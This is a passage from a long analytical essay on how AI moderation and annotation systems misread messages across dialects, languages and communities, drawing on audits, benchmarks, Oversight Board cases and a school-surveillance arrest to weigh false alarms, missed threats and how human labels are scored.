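The low scores are weaker evidence against the systems than they appear. Annotators agreed slightly less than expected by chance on whether the n-word was reclaimed, so their majority vote is close to arbitrary and no system could be expected to match it. The audit also counts a post as derogatory if most annotators saw no reclamation in it, but neither "reclaimed" nor "derogatory" fits one of the f-word posts, which is about smoking and uses the word in its British sense of "cigarette".

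WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post, so its result doesn't depend on these fine judgments. A platform that used it to moderate posts would constantly silence people. However, its developers designed it to check requests to chatbots, and this test used social media posts, so the result is weak evidence of how well it does its intended job.

### Did definitions help?

Chance and Chang then added explanations of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt. F1 for detecting reclaimed posts rose for GPT-4o, Omni-Moderation, Gemma 2 and ShieldGemma, but fell for Llama 3.1 and WildLlama. They couldn't test LlamaGuard 3 or WildGuard this way because those models' answers don't vary with the prompt.

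ShieldGemma's results show how a higher score can mislead. The model estimates the probability that a post breaks a written policy. When researchers added a line saying that reclaimed language does not break the policy, the model's F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.64. But the estimated probability fell by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed uses and also by 0.06 for derogatory ones. For the n-word, the falls were 0.15 and 0.13, so the model had mostly become more lenient. A platform that added this line would silence fewer people and probably miss more abuse.

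The general-purpose models used words from the new prompt to explain their answers, whichever answer they gave. "Reclamatory", one of those words, became one of the most characteristic terms in their reasons for calling a post derogatory. Before the new prompt, their explanations more often cited features of the post, such as emojis.

Chance and Chang conclude that definitions can't supply the contextual judgment this task requires. They are probably right, but their second prompt added both the definitions and an instruction to assume, as the annotators had to, that the author was an insider. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the information about the author rather than from the definitions. Neither prompt included the surrounding conversation, so the audit can't show how much real context would help.

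The earlier study suggests that the author's identity matters a lot, at least for one of the slurs. Chance and colleagues compared Perspective API's scores, which run from 0 to 1, with the share of annotators who wanted each post reported. For the n-word, the average difference was 0.14 when annotators assumed an outsider had written the post, but 0.42 when they assumed an insider had. In effect, Perspective API scored every post as if an outsider had written it. For the f-word and the b-word, the average difference was similar under both assumptions.

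All four general-purpose models in the audit are more than two years old. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (Zhang, Peng and Loftin, 2026) tested newer ones, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found both errors again. When told to flag only seriously offensive wording, the models often flagged mild, joking or quoted words as well. When told to flag hostile intent in a set of online comments, GPT-5.2 found only 33 percent of the hostile ones and Gemini 25 percent, but on another dataset they found 90 and 80 percent. The answers treated as correct came from rules applied to GPT-4.1's ratings. In a check on 200 texts, the answers for intent matched the majority judgment of five people 84 percent of the time.

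### The same two errors in eleven languages

In an October 2026 paper, Sabadin and colleagues tested whether one language community can suffer both errors. They used sentences that native speakers had written or checked for hate-speech tests in eleven languages. Some were harmless but resembled hate, such as a reply that quotes an insult to condemn it. Others were hateful but contained no slurs, swearing or open insults. They ran five freely available systems on these sentences: a keyword list, a toxicity classifier and three language models built to screen messages.

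The table shows results for the two larger language models in five of the languages. "Ranking" is the probability that a model scores a random hateful sentence above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance. The last column averages individual native speakers' accuracy on the harmless sentences and their accuracy on the hateful ones. For yes-or-no answers, this average is comparable to the ranking score.

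| Language | Qwen3Guard 8B: harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard 8B: hate missed | Qwen3Guard 8B: ranking | PolyGuard: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: hate missed | PolyGuard: ranking | Native speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26% | 9% | 0.84 | 61% | 1% | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| Spanish | 31% | 9% | 0.81 | 64% | 4% | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| Mandarin | 23% | 24% | 0.80 | 61% | 6% | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Arabic | 29% | 63% | 0.59 | 69% | 16% | 0.59 | 0.86 |
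| Romanised Hindi | 20% | 77% | 0.54 | 57% | 40% | 0.54 | 0.92 |

The systems did reliably worse than native speakers in 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language. Three of the four exceptions were in French, where native speakers called 55 percent of the supposedly harmless sentences hateful.

Sabadin and colleagues' main example of one community suffering both errors is PolyGuard's performance in Arabic. PolyGuard flagged more harmless sentences in Arabic than in any other language, and missed more hate there than in any language except romanised Hindi. But by their own calculation, the differences between languages in how many harmless sentences it flagged were no larger than chance would produce, so it may not silence Arabic speakers more than others. Arabic speakers still suffer both errors, because PolyGuard flags over two thirds of their harmless sentences and misses far more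 of the hate aimed at them than it misses in English.

Larger models helped more in some languages than in others. From the small to the large version of Qwen3Guard, the average ranking score in nine of the languages rose from 0.65 to 0.81, but the score rose only from 0.55 to 0.59 in Arabic and stayed at 0.54 in romanised Hindi. Qwen3Guard missed over three quarters of the hate in Hindi, but it also flagged fewer harmless sentences there than in any other language. A company that reported only the second kind of error would make the model's treatment of Hindi look fair.

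These results don't establish that the systems classify messages by vocabulary. A model that processes Arabic poorly would also flag harmless sentences and miss hateful ones. Sabadin and colleagues also argue that a system trained to recognise behaviour, such as asking a child to keep a secret, would work more evenly across languages. They say they haven't tested this, because suitable test sets don't exist yet. All three run or advise a company that sells systems of this kind.

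The test also used the screening models outside their intended task, which was to judge requests to chatbots. It didn't include any large general-purpose model.

### What local annotators add

Sabadin and colleagues draw partly on *AfriHate*, a set of tweets in 15 African languages that native speakers labelled hateful, abusive or neutral. In it, Muhammad and colleagues note that platforms have made both errors in the Global South, leaving some content unmoderated and removing other content because of keywords taken out of context.

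Researchers searched for Hausa tweets using words that Hausa speakers had listed as hateful or abusive, and most of the tweets they found were neutral. This happened because the meaning of words like "aboki" depends on the region. A platform that deleted tweets containing these words would have removed mostly harmless ones.

Muhammad and colleagues also tested GPT-4o, now an old model. With 20 labelled examples in the prompt, its average F1 over the three categories was about 71 out of 100, ranging from 58 in Hausa to 85 in Swahili. A much smaller model that they trained on all the languages together averaged 78.

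GPT-4o did far worse in Hausa than in Swahili, but disagreement between annotators can't explain the difference, because the Hausa annotators agreed more (kappa 0.75) than the Swahili ones (0.55). People who knew Hausa could mostly settle what the tweets meant, while GPT-4o could not. The researchers say that nobody should use models trained on their data to remove posts automatically, and that native or near-native speakers should stay involved.

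### Speaking the language isn't enough

Human moderators make the same two errors. *Content Moderation in the Global South* (Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur, 2025) brings together studies of Maghrebi Arabic, Kiswahili, Tamil and Quechua by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights organisation. Of 562 frequent social media users surveyed, 41 percent said a platform had removed or restricted something they posted. The figure was 58 percent for Tamil, 42 percent for Quechua, 41 percent for Maghrebi Arabic and 22 percent for Kiswahili. These are users' own reports, and some of the posts may well have broken the rules.

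Former Quechua moderators said they worked from rules written in Spanish and had to leave some harmful posts up because the Quechua terms had no Spanish equivalent. Some users noticed this and wrote in Quechua to avoid moderation. Tamil users said platforms ignored caste-based harassment because policies written in the United States didn't mention it.

Companies often assume that anyone who speaks a language can moderate posts from every country where it is spoken. Elswah and colleagues found Tunisians reviewing posts from the Gulf and Kenyans reviewing most Kiswahili posts, including those from Tanzania. Moderators had to review 700 to 1,000 items a day, which in an eight-hour shift leaves about 30 to 40 seconds for each, too little time to find out whether an unfamiliar phrase is an insult in another country.

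For *Think Outside the Data*, Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha (2025) interviewed 22 AI experts who work on harmful content in the same four languages, and they too attribute the trouble to systemic problems as well as a lack of data.

TikTok has tried adapting its rules to local norms. Moderators told Elswah and colleagues that they would remove a video of a woman in short sleeves if it came from a Gulf country, but not if it came from Tunisia. Such rules account for local meaning, but they also silence people who want to challenge the norm. JamiiForums, a Tanzanian platform, assigns moderators posts from their own country. Elswah and colleagues found this promising, although the site has only three million users, far fewer than Facebook.

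Several decisions by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation of Facebook and Instagram, have depended on local meanings. *Comment on Kenyan Politics Using a Designated Slur* concerns a comment that used the word "tugeges" about a group of Kenyan voters. Meta had put the word on its list of slurs and removed the comment. The Board overturned the removal. It agreed that the comment was negative about these voters, but found that the word should not have counted as a slur when the comment appeared.

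In another case, an Instagram account about queer life in Arabic culture posted pictures in November 2021 of Arabic words that people use against men they consider effeminate, and explained each one. One moderator restored the post after an appeal, the next removed it again, and a third upheld the removal. All the moderators who reviewed it spoke fluent Arabic. The Oversight Board decided that the post should have stayed up because an exception in Meta's policy already covered it. The Board also doubted that Meta could draw up good lists of slurs without regularly asking the groups they target, country by country.

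The people the Board consulted didn't want Meta to declare such words harmless either. They warned that it is difficult to say a slur has been reclaimed and offends no one. Chance and colleagues' annotators rarely agreed about a post, which supports that warning.

The problem persists. The Oversight Board's *Slurs in Positive Context* (2026) covers five posts whose writers used slurs for themselves or in a positive way. One was a video from India about Udaiya Chamar, a 19th-century revolutionary. "Chamar" is also a caste slur that some Dalits have reclaimed. According to Meta's *Slurs in Positive Context*, Meta removed all five posts, then decided it had been wrong and restored them after the Board raised them. If the Tamil users are right about caste harassment, platforms in India have removed a tribute to a man with a Dalit name while leaving up caste abuse. The two reports concern different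 posts and possibly different companies, so they don't amount to a measurement.

### A joke in a school chat

In August 2023, a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee was chatting with friends through her school e-mail account. They had been teasing her about her tan and calling her "Mexican", though she isn't. When one of them asked what she was doing on Thursday, she answered, "on Thursday we kill all the Mexico's".

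Gaggle, a program her school used to monitor pupils' accounts, detected the message, and officers arrested her that morning. Lurye (2025) reported the case for the Associated Press in *Schools are using AI to spy on students*. The girl's mother says officers interrogated and strip-searched her daughter and kept her in a cell overnight. The family's lawsuit says her parents couldn't speak to her until the next day. A court later confined her to her home for eight weeks, sent her to an alternative school for 20 days and required a psychological evaluation.

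Her mother called the remark "wrong" and "stupid", but said the context showed it wasn't a threat. She blamed software that picks up words without looking at context. Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, replied that the school hadn't used the program for its intended purpose, which is to find early warning signs before a problem becomes a matter for the police. "I wish that was treated as a teachable moment, not a law enforcement moment," he said.

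He has a point, though he also has an interest in blaming the school. It was reasonable for the software to show a message about killing people to an adult, who could have read the rest of the chat and talked to the girl. Flagging it was a mistake only if a flag was supposed to mean that the threat was real. Tennessee had also just passed a law requiring schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately, which left staff less room to treat the message as a bad joke.

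### False alarms and real threats

The best figures on how often such software is wrong come from Lawrence, Kansas, where the Associated Press obtained the school district's records. Gaggle alerted the district to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. School officials judged almost two thirds of them to be false alarms, including more than 200 that came from homework. Real emergencies are rare among pupils' messages, so even a good detector will produce many false alarms. One student said Gaggle had flagged her for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health". The district later changed the settings to reduce false alerts.

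A precision of one third may be acceptable if the correct alerts include one about a child who is about to die. Lawrence officials say the program has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. A student journalist at a Florida school testing a similar program reported that two pupils typed something threatening about a teacher and deleted it, and that staff took them away about five minutes later. Because the pupils had deleted the message, probably nobody would have known about it without the software.

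In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years led authorities to send children to hospital for involuntary mental health evaluations 72 times. Some of those children may have been in serious danger, but a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center says many children remember such evaluations as traumatic rather than helpful. The figures don't show how many of the 72 evaluations were needed. The reports don't give the number of threats the software missed in any of these districts, so its recall is unknown.

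### Would a model that saw the whole chat do better?

These reports do not show that a large language model made the error in Tennessee, or that the figures from Kansas and Florida involve one. Lurye says such programs use "artificial intelligence", which could mean anything from a keyword filter with some machine learning to a language model.

A current model that read the whole chat would probably recognise the joke. The girl's answer makes little sense as a plan but is easy to understand as a reply to friends who had just called her Mexican. The best recent models identify irony in sitcom dialogue at least as often as native speakers do. But they chose from a list of possible meanings when tested, and a screenwriter's joke is usually clearer than a teenager's.

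Even the chat might not show whether a threat is real, because people who intend violence sometimes joke about it, and pupils who knew that the software ignored jokes could add a laughing emoji to a real threat. A model that treated a friendly tone as proof of a joke would then miss the threat, which is more dangerous than a false alarm. Whether or not the girl was joking, her message might also have hurt a Mexican classmate who saw it, and an alert limited to "threat" or "no threat" can't record that.

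The audits of reclaimed slurs and of the eleven languages both used single messages, so they don't measure how much the surrounding conversation would help. A school district could test this with old alerts whose outcomes it knows. It could give a model first the flagged message and then the whole chat, and count the false alarms and missed threats each time. Pupils could help judge which messages were jokes. The model would have to read far more of pupils' private conversation than the sentence that set off the alert. Sabadin and colleagues acknowledge this drawback for any system that judges behaviour in context.

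Even a correct reading might not have kept the girl out of jail. If the school believed that the law required it to report even joking threats, it would still have reported hers after seeing a note that she was joking.

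## Whose reading counts as correct

The mother of the girl in Tennessee said her daughter wasn't making a threat, but the school had to follow a law on reporting threats. Nobody can judge whether a model labelled such a message correctly without first deciding what makes a label correct. Any score that compares a model's answers with human labels depends on the same decision.

### One message, four labels

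Femi hasn't written in the family chat for three months. When he posts a photo, his aunt Bisi replies, "look who finally remembered us". A researcher could choose a sentiment label for Bisi's reply in four ways.

| What makes the label right | What the researcher finds | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The writer's intention | Bisi was delighted and meant to welcome him | Positive |
| The addressee's understanding | Femi took it as a reproach and apologised | Negative |
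| The majority of insiders | Three of five relatives see both affection and complaint | Mixed |
| A written rule | Annotators may label only feelings that the words state, and these state none | Neutral |

A model that answers "positive" is right by one standard and wrong by the other three.

A clinic that wants to know what a patient needs should care most about what she meant. But researchers who work with old messages can rarely ask the writers, and writers aren't always reliable. Someone accused of harassment, for example, has a good reason to say he was joking. If the question is whether a message hurt somebody, how the addressee understood it matters more, though that is also only one person's reading, and that person may already feel guilty, as Femi did.

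The majority reading among insiders shows how people in the community would usually take a message, but a vote among five relatives can't establish what Bisi meant. A written rule helps different people reach the same label and gives users something to appeal to. It can still be wrong about a community, as Meta's list of slurs was in the case of the Kenyan comment.

Most tests of language models mix the last two standards by asking insiders to apply a written definition, but the two can conflict. In *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. Three native speakers of each dialect labelled its comments as sexist or not, using a definition that covers demeaning or discriminating against women, reinforcing stereotypes about them and justifying harm to them.

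GPT-5.6 Terra received the same definition and flagged too many comments. Bazaid examined 89 comments that it wrongly flagged but two smaller Arabic models labelled correctly. Of these, 35 gave religious advice or advice about modesty, and all three annotators had called 23 of the 35 harmless. One comment told a "sister" that Muslim women are obliged to wear the hijab. Someone applying the definition strictly could defend the model's answer, but the annotators evidently saw ordinary religious advice. The annotators had also studied examples of borderline comments that the model never received, so the model may just have had poorer instructions.

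### Careless, unclear or divided

Two people may label a message differently because one was careless, because the message is unclear, or because they belong to parts of the community that interpret such messages differently.

Bazaid and Zubiaga checked their nine annotators for carelessness by including comments with an obvious answer and showing some comments twice. Each annotator got at least 95 percent of the obvious comments right, and on average they gave the same label to 93 percent of the repeated comments. Yet the three annotators for a dialect disagreed on 34 percent of comments. One Moroccan annotator labeled 33 percent of the comments sexist, while another labeled 55 percent sexist. Since the annotators were so consistent, they probably had different standards for what counts as sexist.

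Saha, Pandey and colleagues (2025), in *Reading between the Lines*, checked for careless answers differently. They asked 50 people in India, Mexico and the United States to mark anything they didn't understand in English-language book reviews. They then discarded 93 of the 761 responses as self-contradictory, for example when someone marked a passage after claiming to understand everything. Even then, people in the same country agreed only weakly about which reviews contained unfamiliar cultural references (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.34 in Mexico and 0.26 in India), and the Americans agreed more with the Indians and Mexicans than with one another. This is weak evidence about shared conventions, because what people fail to understand depends partly on what they have read. But it suggests that "an American reader" is too broad a category.

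Researchers need several annotators from each part of a community to tell whether a message is unclear or the community is divided. If Femi's older relatives disagree among themselves about Bisi's reply, and so do the younger ones, the reply is probably unclear, and the earlier messages might settle what it means. If the older relatives all read it as a welcome and the younger ones all read it as a reproach, the two generations probably have different conventions, as they do for the smiling emoji on WeChat. More context might not make them agree. Class, region and religion can divide a community in the same way.

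Few datasets are large enough to show this. Bazaid and Zubiaga cite an earlier one in which three annotators who differed in gender and religiousness disagreed systematically about what was misogynistic, but with only three people, personality could explain the disagreement. In their own study, two men and one woman, all aged 20 to 31, labeled the comments in each dialect. The men could therefore outvote the woman on whether a comment was sexist, and the labels don't show how older people would have voted.

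Researchers also affect how much disagreement they find when they decide who counts as an insider. After a pilot in which some participants' labels differed markedly from the others', Bazaid and Zubiaga accepted only citizens who had been born in the country and still lived there. This rule excludes people who don't know the conventions, but also emigrants who write to their families every day.

### What a majority vote discards

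Suppose five insiders judge whether each of ten messages is hurtful, and two models do the same.

| Insiders who call the message hurtful | Number of messages | Model A's answer | Model B's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 4 | Hurtful | Hurtful |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | Harmless | Hurtful |
| 0 of 5 | 3 | Harmless | Hurtful |

By majority vote, seven messages are hurtful and three are harmless. Both models get seven right and score 70 percent, even though model B labels every message hurtful.

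Another way to score the models is to give each answer credit equal to the share of insiders who agree with it. Model A gets full credit for the seven unanimous messages and 0.4 for each of the other three, which makes 8.2 out of 10. Model B gets 4 for the messages that everyone finds hurtful, 0.6 for each of the three disputed ones and nothing for the rest, which makes 5.8. No model that has to answer yes or no could score more than 8.8, because some insiders will disagree with any answer to the disputed messages. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) describes a similar calculation for hate speech on TikTok, in which every flag counts as partly right and partly wrong, in proportions estimated from the annotators' votes.

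The scoring method can change which model wins. Bazaid and Zubiaga describe a 2023 contest to detect sexism in English and Spanish tweets, with six annotators for each tweet. The team that came first when scored against the majority labels ranked 14th to 16th when scored against the full spread of annotators' answers.

If a model can answer with a percentage, researchers can measure how far that answer is from the insiders' split. Bazaid and Zubiaga use the Manhattan distance, which for a yes-or-no label is 2 × |*s* − *ŝ*|, where *s* is the share of annotators who said yes and *ŝ* is the model's estimate of that share. If three of five insiders call a message hurtful, an answer of "hurtful" counts as 100 percent and is 2 × |0.6 − 1| = 0.8 away, while an answer of 60 percent is exactly right. A model could exploit this measure on closely divided messages by always answering 50 percent. It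 would be only 0.2 away on this message, but 1.0 away on every unanimous one.

Some of the small Arabic models did something like this after training on the annotators' vote shares. They usually came closer to the annotators on disputed comments and moved further away on unanimous ones. None of the models tested reliably predicted which comments people would dispute. The best ranked a disputed comment above a unanimous one 67 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for a simple program based only on which words occurred. GPT-5.6 Terra reached at most 62 percent. A platform therefore can't assume that its model will be uncertain about the same messages as its users.

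Models also appear to agree more with people when they are compared with a majority vote instead of with individuals. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared models with three human coders. Agreement, again measured by alpha, was on average 0.08 higher with the coders' majority vote than with their individual labels, even though the models' answers were the same in both cases.

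A minority within a community loses most from this. *AltRA-Test* (2026) proposes a way to test whether a model can replace human annotators, and tries it on a simulated community with two groups that label messages differently. A model that agreed with the larger group usually passed, but one that agreed with the smaller group rarely did when the larger group dominated, even though it represented members of the community just as faithfully. When people hardly agree, even a model that answers at random can pass. The paper therefore recommends using the test only where agreement is at least 0.2, a level that the annotators of reclaimed slurs often failed to reach.

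Asking several models instead of several people is unlikely to restore the lost disagreement. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) reports that pairs of models gave conflicting labels to 10–20 percent of examples in a safety dataset, and cites earlier research in which models disagreed less than people did.

Keeping the spread of answers shows how a community would interpret a message, but it is not always the right choice. If the question is what Bisi meant, one cousin who knows her well may be right and the other four wrong.

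### Model judges and the errors residents notice

Many benchmarks now use a model judge in place of human readers. *JuICE* (2026), from researchers at KAIST in South Korea, Google and Universitas Gadjah Mada in Indonesia, tested whether such judges notice what residents notice. It contains 1,050 pairs, each made up of a request and a model's reply, set in the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh. The requests are for stories, ideas or advice, and the researchers wrote them or took them from an existing dataset. In one reply, a character in Bangladesh sits in a coffee shop where a local reader would expect a roadside tea stall. In another, an Indonesian city smells pleasantly of jasmine, but jasmine reminds Indonesians of funerals and ceremonies.

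Two native speakers from a pool of 44, along with Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, marked the cultural and linguistic errors in each reply. People then checked every marked passage, and an error stayed in the dataset only if all its checkers agreed. This left 7,470 errors. The researchers asked ten models to find them, and counted an error as found if the passage a model marked overlapped enough with the one in the dataset.

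| Model judge | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.59 | 0.34 | 0.43 |

The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, missed almost half of the errors, and more than half of the passages it marked weren't on the dataset's list of errors. Some of those may still have been errors, since the researchers don't claim their list is complete. No model's recall was higher than 0.48 on the errors that people had found for themselves.

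People also missed many errors. They found an average of 2.26 per reply, and the final dataset has about seven, so models must have found many that people only agreed with afterwards. A model can therefore help people catch errors they would otherwise miss. For the same reason, a low F1 here doesn't show that a judge is worse than one resident working alone.

The judges' uneven detection of different kinds of error is a bigger problem than their average detection rate. The six best judges found between 36 and 72 percent of straightforward language mistakes, but only 19 to 31 percent of omissions of something any local reader would expect. If one reply has ten such omissions and another has five language mistakes, a judge that finds 25 percent of omissions and 60 percent of language mistakes will report, on average, 2.5 errors in the first reply and 3 in the second. It would rank the first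 reply as better even though that reply has twice as many errors.

Explaining the types of error to Gemma 4 and giving it examples raised its recall only from 0.34 to 0.39, and its precision fell.

A benchmark therefore deserves little trust if it asks a model whether a reply is culturally appropriate but gives it nothing to check against. The judge in the taarof study was given a description of the suitable reply, which made the task easier, and it nearly always agreed with people. But such a judge can't detect an error that nobody thought to describe, like the guest in "our home" at the cinema.

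*JuICE* includes an error only if everyone who checked it agreed, so it leaves out the errors that residents disputed. Most of its annotators came from universities, so it probably contains more of the errors that young, educated people notice.

### Benchmarks and their idea of culture

*Hire Your Anthropologist!* (AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) examines 20 tests of how well models handle culture. It distinguishes four ideas of culture behind such tests: facts that people know, values they prefer, behaviour that depends on the situation, and stereotypes that a model might repeat. Most prominent tests rely on facts and values, whereas understanding Bisi's reply depends mainly on the situation.

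They also list six common faults. Many tests draw on websites whose users are mostly Western and urban, treat a country as a culture, let a few annotators represent a whole group, reduce moral judgments to survey scales, assume that everyone in the group agrees, or leave out the context. By their count, letting a few annotators represent a group is much more common than treating a country as a culture. They want communities and social scientists to help design tests that record disputes and accept more than one answer where insiders disagree.

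They chose the tests by hand and ran no models, so they don't show how much these faults change a model's score. The contest on sexist tweets suggests that assuming readers agree can change scores a great deal. Their criticism also applies to much of the evidence about everyday messages, including the norms survey in 90 societies, which compares models with national averages.

Havaldar, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-Aware Conversations*, tried to build a test that accepts several answers, a principle they call "subjective correctness". They had OpenAI's o3 model write 48 short conversations, each with five possible replies that have the same content but differ in style. When a friend asks what changed after a failed exam, for example, the replies range from proud to humble. The researchers checked all the replies themselves and edited about 30. Three people from each of eight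 countries then chose the reply that suited them best.

The replies are numbered from 1 to 5. For each conversation and country, the accepted range is the mean of the three people's choices plus or minus 0.674 standard deviations, which would cover the middle half of a normal distribution. The ends of the range are rounded to whole numbers, and a model is correct if its choice falls within them. If the three people chose 1, 2 and 3, the mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 1, so the range of 1.33 to 2.67 rounds to 1 to 3, and replies 1, 2 and 3 all count as correct.

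This works badly when people are divided. If two people chose reply 1 and the third chose reply 5, the range runs from about 0.8 to 3.9, so replies 1 to 4 count as correct. A model could get full marks for choosing 2, 3 or 4, which nobody picked, but would be marked wrong for choosing 5, which one of the three people picked. Giving each reply credit in proportion to the number of people who chose it would avoid this.

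Five models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, averaged 64 percent for both the United States and the Netherlands and 49 percent for India. Havaldar and colleagues conclude that models adapt best to Western styles. However, the test was easier for countries whose three annotators disagreed more, because a wider range of replies counted as correct. When three of the five possible replies are accepted, a random guess is right 60 percent of the time. The gap between countries could therefore come partly from how often the three annotators chosen for each country happened to agree.

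### Finding culture where there is none

A model can also err by treating an ordinary message as culturally special. In the study of book reviews, Saha and colleagues asked GPT-4o to act as a reader from each country and mark the passages that such a reader wouldn't understand for cultural reasons. MBZUAI's *What LLMs get wrong about culture* (2025), an article from the researchers' university, reports a recall of 65 percent and a precision of 49 percent, which means that about half of the passages GPT-4o marked were not cultural difficulties for those readers. A reading assistant built this way would often explain things its users already understand.

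Models make a similar error with stereotypes. In *Cultural (In)Competence*, Spliethöver, Lötfering and colleagues (2026) gave models statements about social groups and asked whether people in the United States, the Netherlands or China would recognise each one as a stereotype. The models answered yes far too often for all three countries. With English prompts, GPT-5.2 correctly rejected only 13 percent of the statements that Americans don't recognise as stereotypes. Every statement in the test is a stereotype somewhere in the world, so the model may have understood the statements well but given too little weight to the country.

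A model may also guess who wrote a message and judge it accordingly. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, wrote the same 20 messages in both standard American English and African American English. He asked 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, whether each message was angry and whether it was toxic. All 19 called the African American English versions angry more often, by an average of 15 percentage points, and 18 called them toxic more often, by an average of 9 points.

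There are two explanations for this, with opposite remedies. The models may have inferred that the writer was Black and applied a stereotype, in which case group membership should influence them less. Or they may have judged the dialect by the conventions of standard English, in which case they need more information about the group. In his other experiment, Törnberg put typically Black first names into short biographies, and 18 of the 19 models called the person aggressive more often, but only by about one percentage point. A hint about race alone seems to have had a much smaller effect than the dialect, which favours the second explanation. However, the texts and questions differed between the experiments, and a name may be a weaker hint about race than a dialect.

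A study of German dialects provides evidence for the first explanation. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) reports that telling a model that someone speaks a dialect increased its bias more than showing it text in the dialect did.

Törnberg's results also show that a company could miss stereotyping if it only swapped the names in its test messages. The models rated people with typically Black names as slightly more employable than people with typically White names, perhaps because developers had trained them to avoid the well-known bias against Black names. But when the same models judged people by how they wrote, they rated writers of African American English as employable less often, by an average of 31 percentage points.

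### Do tests of cultural competence reward stereotypes?

Some researchers object that a model can score well on such tests by stereotyping people. If a test compares answers with a national average, a model can get full marks by assuming that everyone from that country would give the average answer, even though it would misread anyone who differs from the average.

In *Alignment by Stereotyping*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this with 1,000 people who had answered the World Values Survey. Seven models predicted each person's answers to 55 questions, first with no information about the person and then with a profile that included age, education, occupation and continent. The profile improved five models' predictions. The correlation between predicted and real answers rose from 0.34 to 0.61 for Llama 3.1 70B, and from 0.58 to 0.61 for GPT-5.1.

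The researchers then checked whether the model's answers or the person's own were closer to the typical answers of that person's demographic group. If the models varied as much as real people do, the model's answers would be closer about 50 percent of the time. When GPT-5.1 was given a profile, its answers were closer for 81 percent of people. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the models gain accuracy by stereotyping.

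Their measure can't fully support that conclusion. A careful forecaster who knows only someone's age, job and continent should also guess close to the group's typical answers to keep errors small. If the forecaster gave exactly the typical answers, the measure would reach 100 percent. Qwen2.5 7B's results are better evidence for the objection. With profiles, its answers were closer to the group's for 69 percent of people, yet its predictions got worse.

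The usual reply to the objection is that ignoring group patterns harms people too. Llama's predictions were poor until it had a profile. The models that Miao and colleagues tested often identified a user's country but still answered in units that people there don't use. A model that assumed nothing about Iranians would accept the taxi driver's offer of a free ride. Native speakers gave suitable replies to 81.8 percent of the scenarios that called for taarof, so the convention is a good first guess about an Iranian stranger, though not a certainty.

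Evidence about the individual should then override the guess, but models don't yet do this well. Zhong and colleagues also replaced the profile with a simulated conversation in which the person asked for career advice. GPT-5.1's answers were then closer to the group's for only 32 percent of people, but their correlation with people's real answers fell to 0.54, lower than with no information at all. The model gave less typical answers but was no better at predicting the individual's, perhaps because a chat about careers reveals little about someone's values.

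Three of the researchers behind the book review study have suggested that models should have "meta-cultural competence", which means recognising that conventions vary and then asking a question or admitting uncertainty, as a considerate visitor would. MBZUAI describes this as a proposal for how to build such models, with many questions still open. The approach would suit an assistant helping Femi answer his aunt, since it could ask him whether she often teases people, but a model labelling her message for a stranger would have nobody to ask.

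## Using models to read messages in diverse communities

If a model misreads Bisi's message while helping Femi write a reply, Femi can delete the draft. The same mistake does far more harm when the model's reading determines how long a patient waits, whether a post stays online or whether the police visit a child.

| What the reading decides | Cost of a miss | Cost of a false alarm | Who can put it right |
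|---|---|---|---|
| A draft reply | The draft ignores a request or accepts a ritual offer | The draft offers help that nobody wanted | The sender, if they know the conventions |
| A place in a queue | An urgent patient waits | Others wait longer, and nurses lose time | A nurse who reads the message later |
| Whether a post stays up | The people it targets go on seeing abuse | Someone loses a harmless post, and perhaps an account | A moderator, after an appeal |
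| Whether to call the police | Someone may get hurt | Officers may question or arrest an innocent person | Often nobody until the police have acted |

Using a model to draft messages is reasonable when the sender knows the community's conventions. Someone who had never heard of taarof wouldn't notice that a polite draft had accepted a ritual offer. A model can also help prioritise a queue of messages, provided that somebody still reads every one, including those labelled "routine". Even the better models in the Indian study of romanised messages missed about a third of emergencies.

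The evidence supports using a model to choose which posts moderators look at first. It doesn't support removing posts automatically when their meaning depends on the writer or the community. Screening models wrongly flagged many harmless sentences, even in English. The evidence is weakest for calling the police based only on a model's reading, partly because real threats are so rare.

### Rare threats and false alarms

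Suppose a company uses a model to monitor pupils' messages for threats. In 100,000 messages written in a dialect the model handles well, 0.5 percent are real threats. The model flags 90 percent of the threats and 2 percent of the harmless messages. In another 100,000 messages, written in a different dialect, threats are just as common and the model flags the same share of them, but it flags 6 percent of the harmless messages.

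| | Familiar dialect | Other dialect |
|---|---|---|
| Real threats | 500 | 500 |
| Threats the model finds | 450 | 450 |
| Harmless messages | 99,500 | 99,500 |
| Harmless messages it flags | 1,990 | 5,970 |
| All flags | 2,440 | 6,420 |
| Share of flags that are right | 18% | 7% |

A pupil who writes 50 harmless messages can expect one false alarm in the first group and three in the second, even though the company could truthfully advertise a recall of 90 percent for both. These numbers are invented, but a gap like this is plausible because models labeled the same messages toxic more often in African American English than in standard English.

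Now suppose a member of staff reads the surrounding chat before anyone calls the police. In each group, she dismisses 90 percent of the false alarms, but also 18 of the 450 real threats. The police then hear about 432 real threats and 199 harmless messages from the first group, so 68 percent of the reports are right. From the second group, they hear about 432 real threats and 597 harmless messages, so 42 percent are right.

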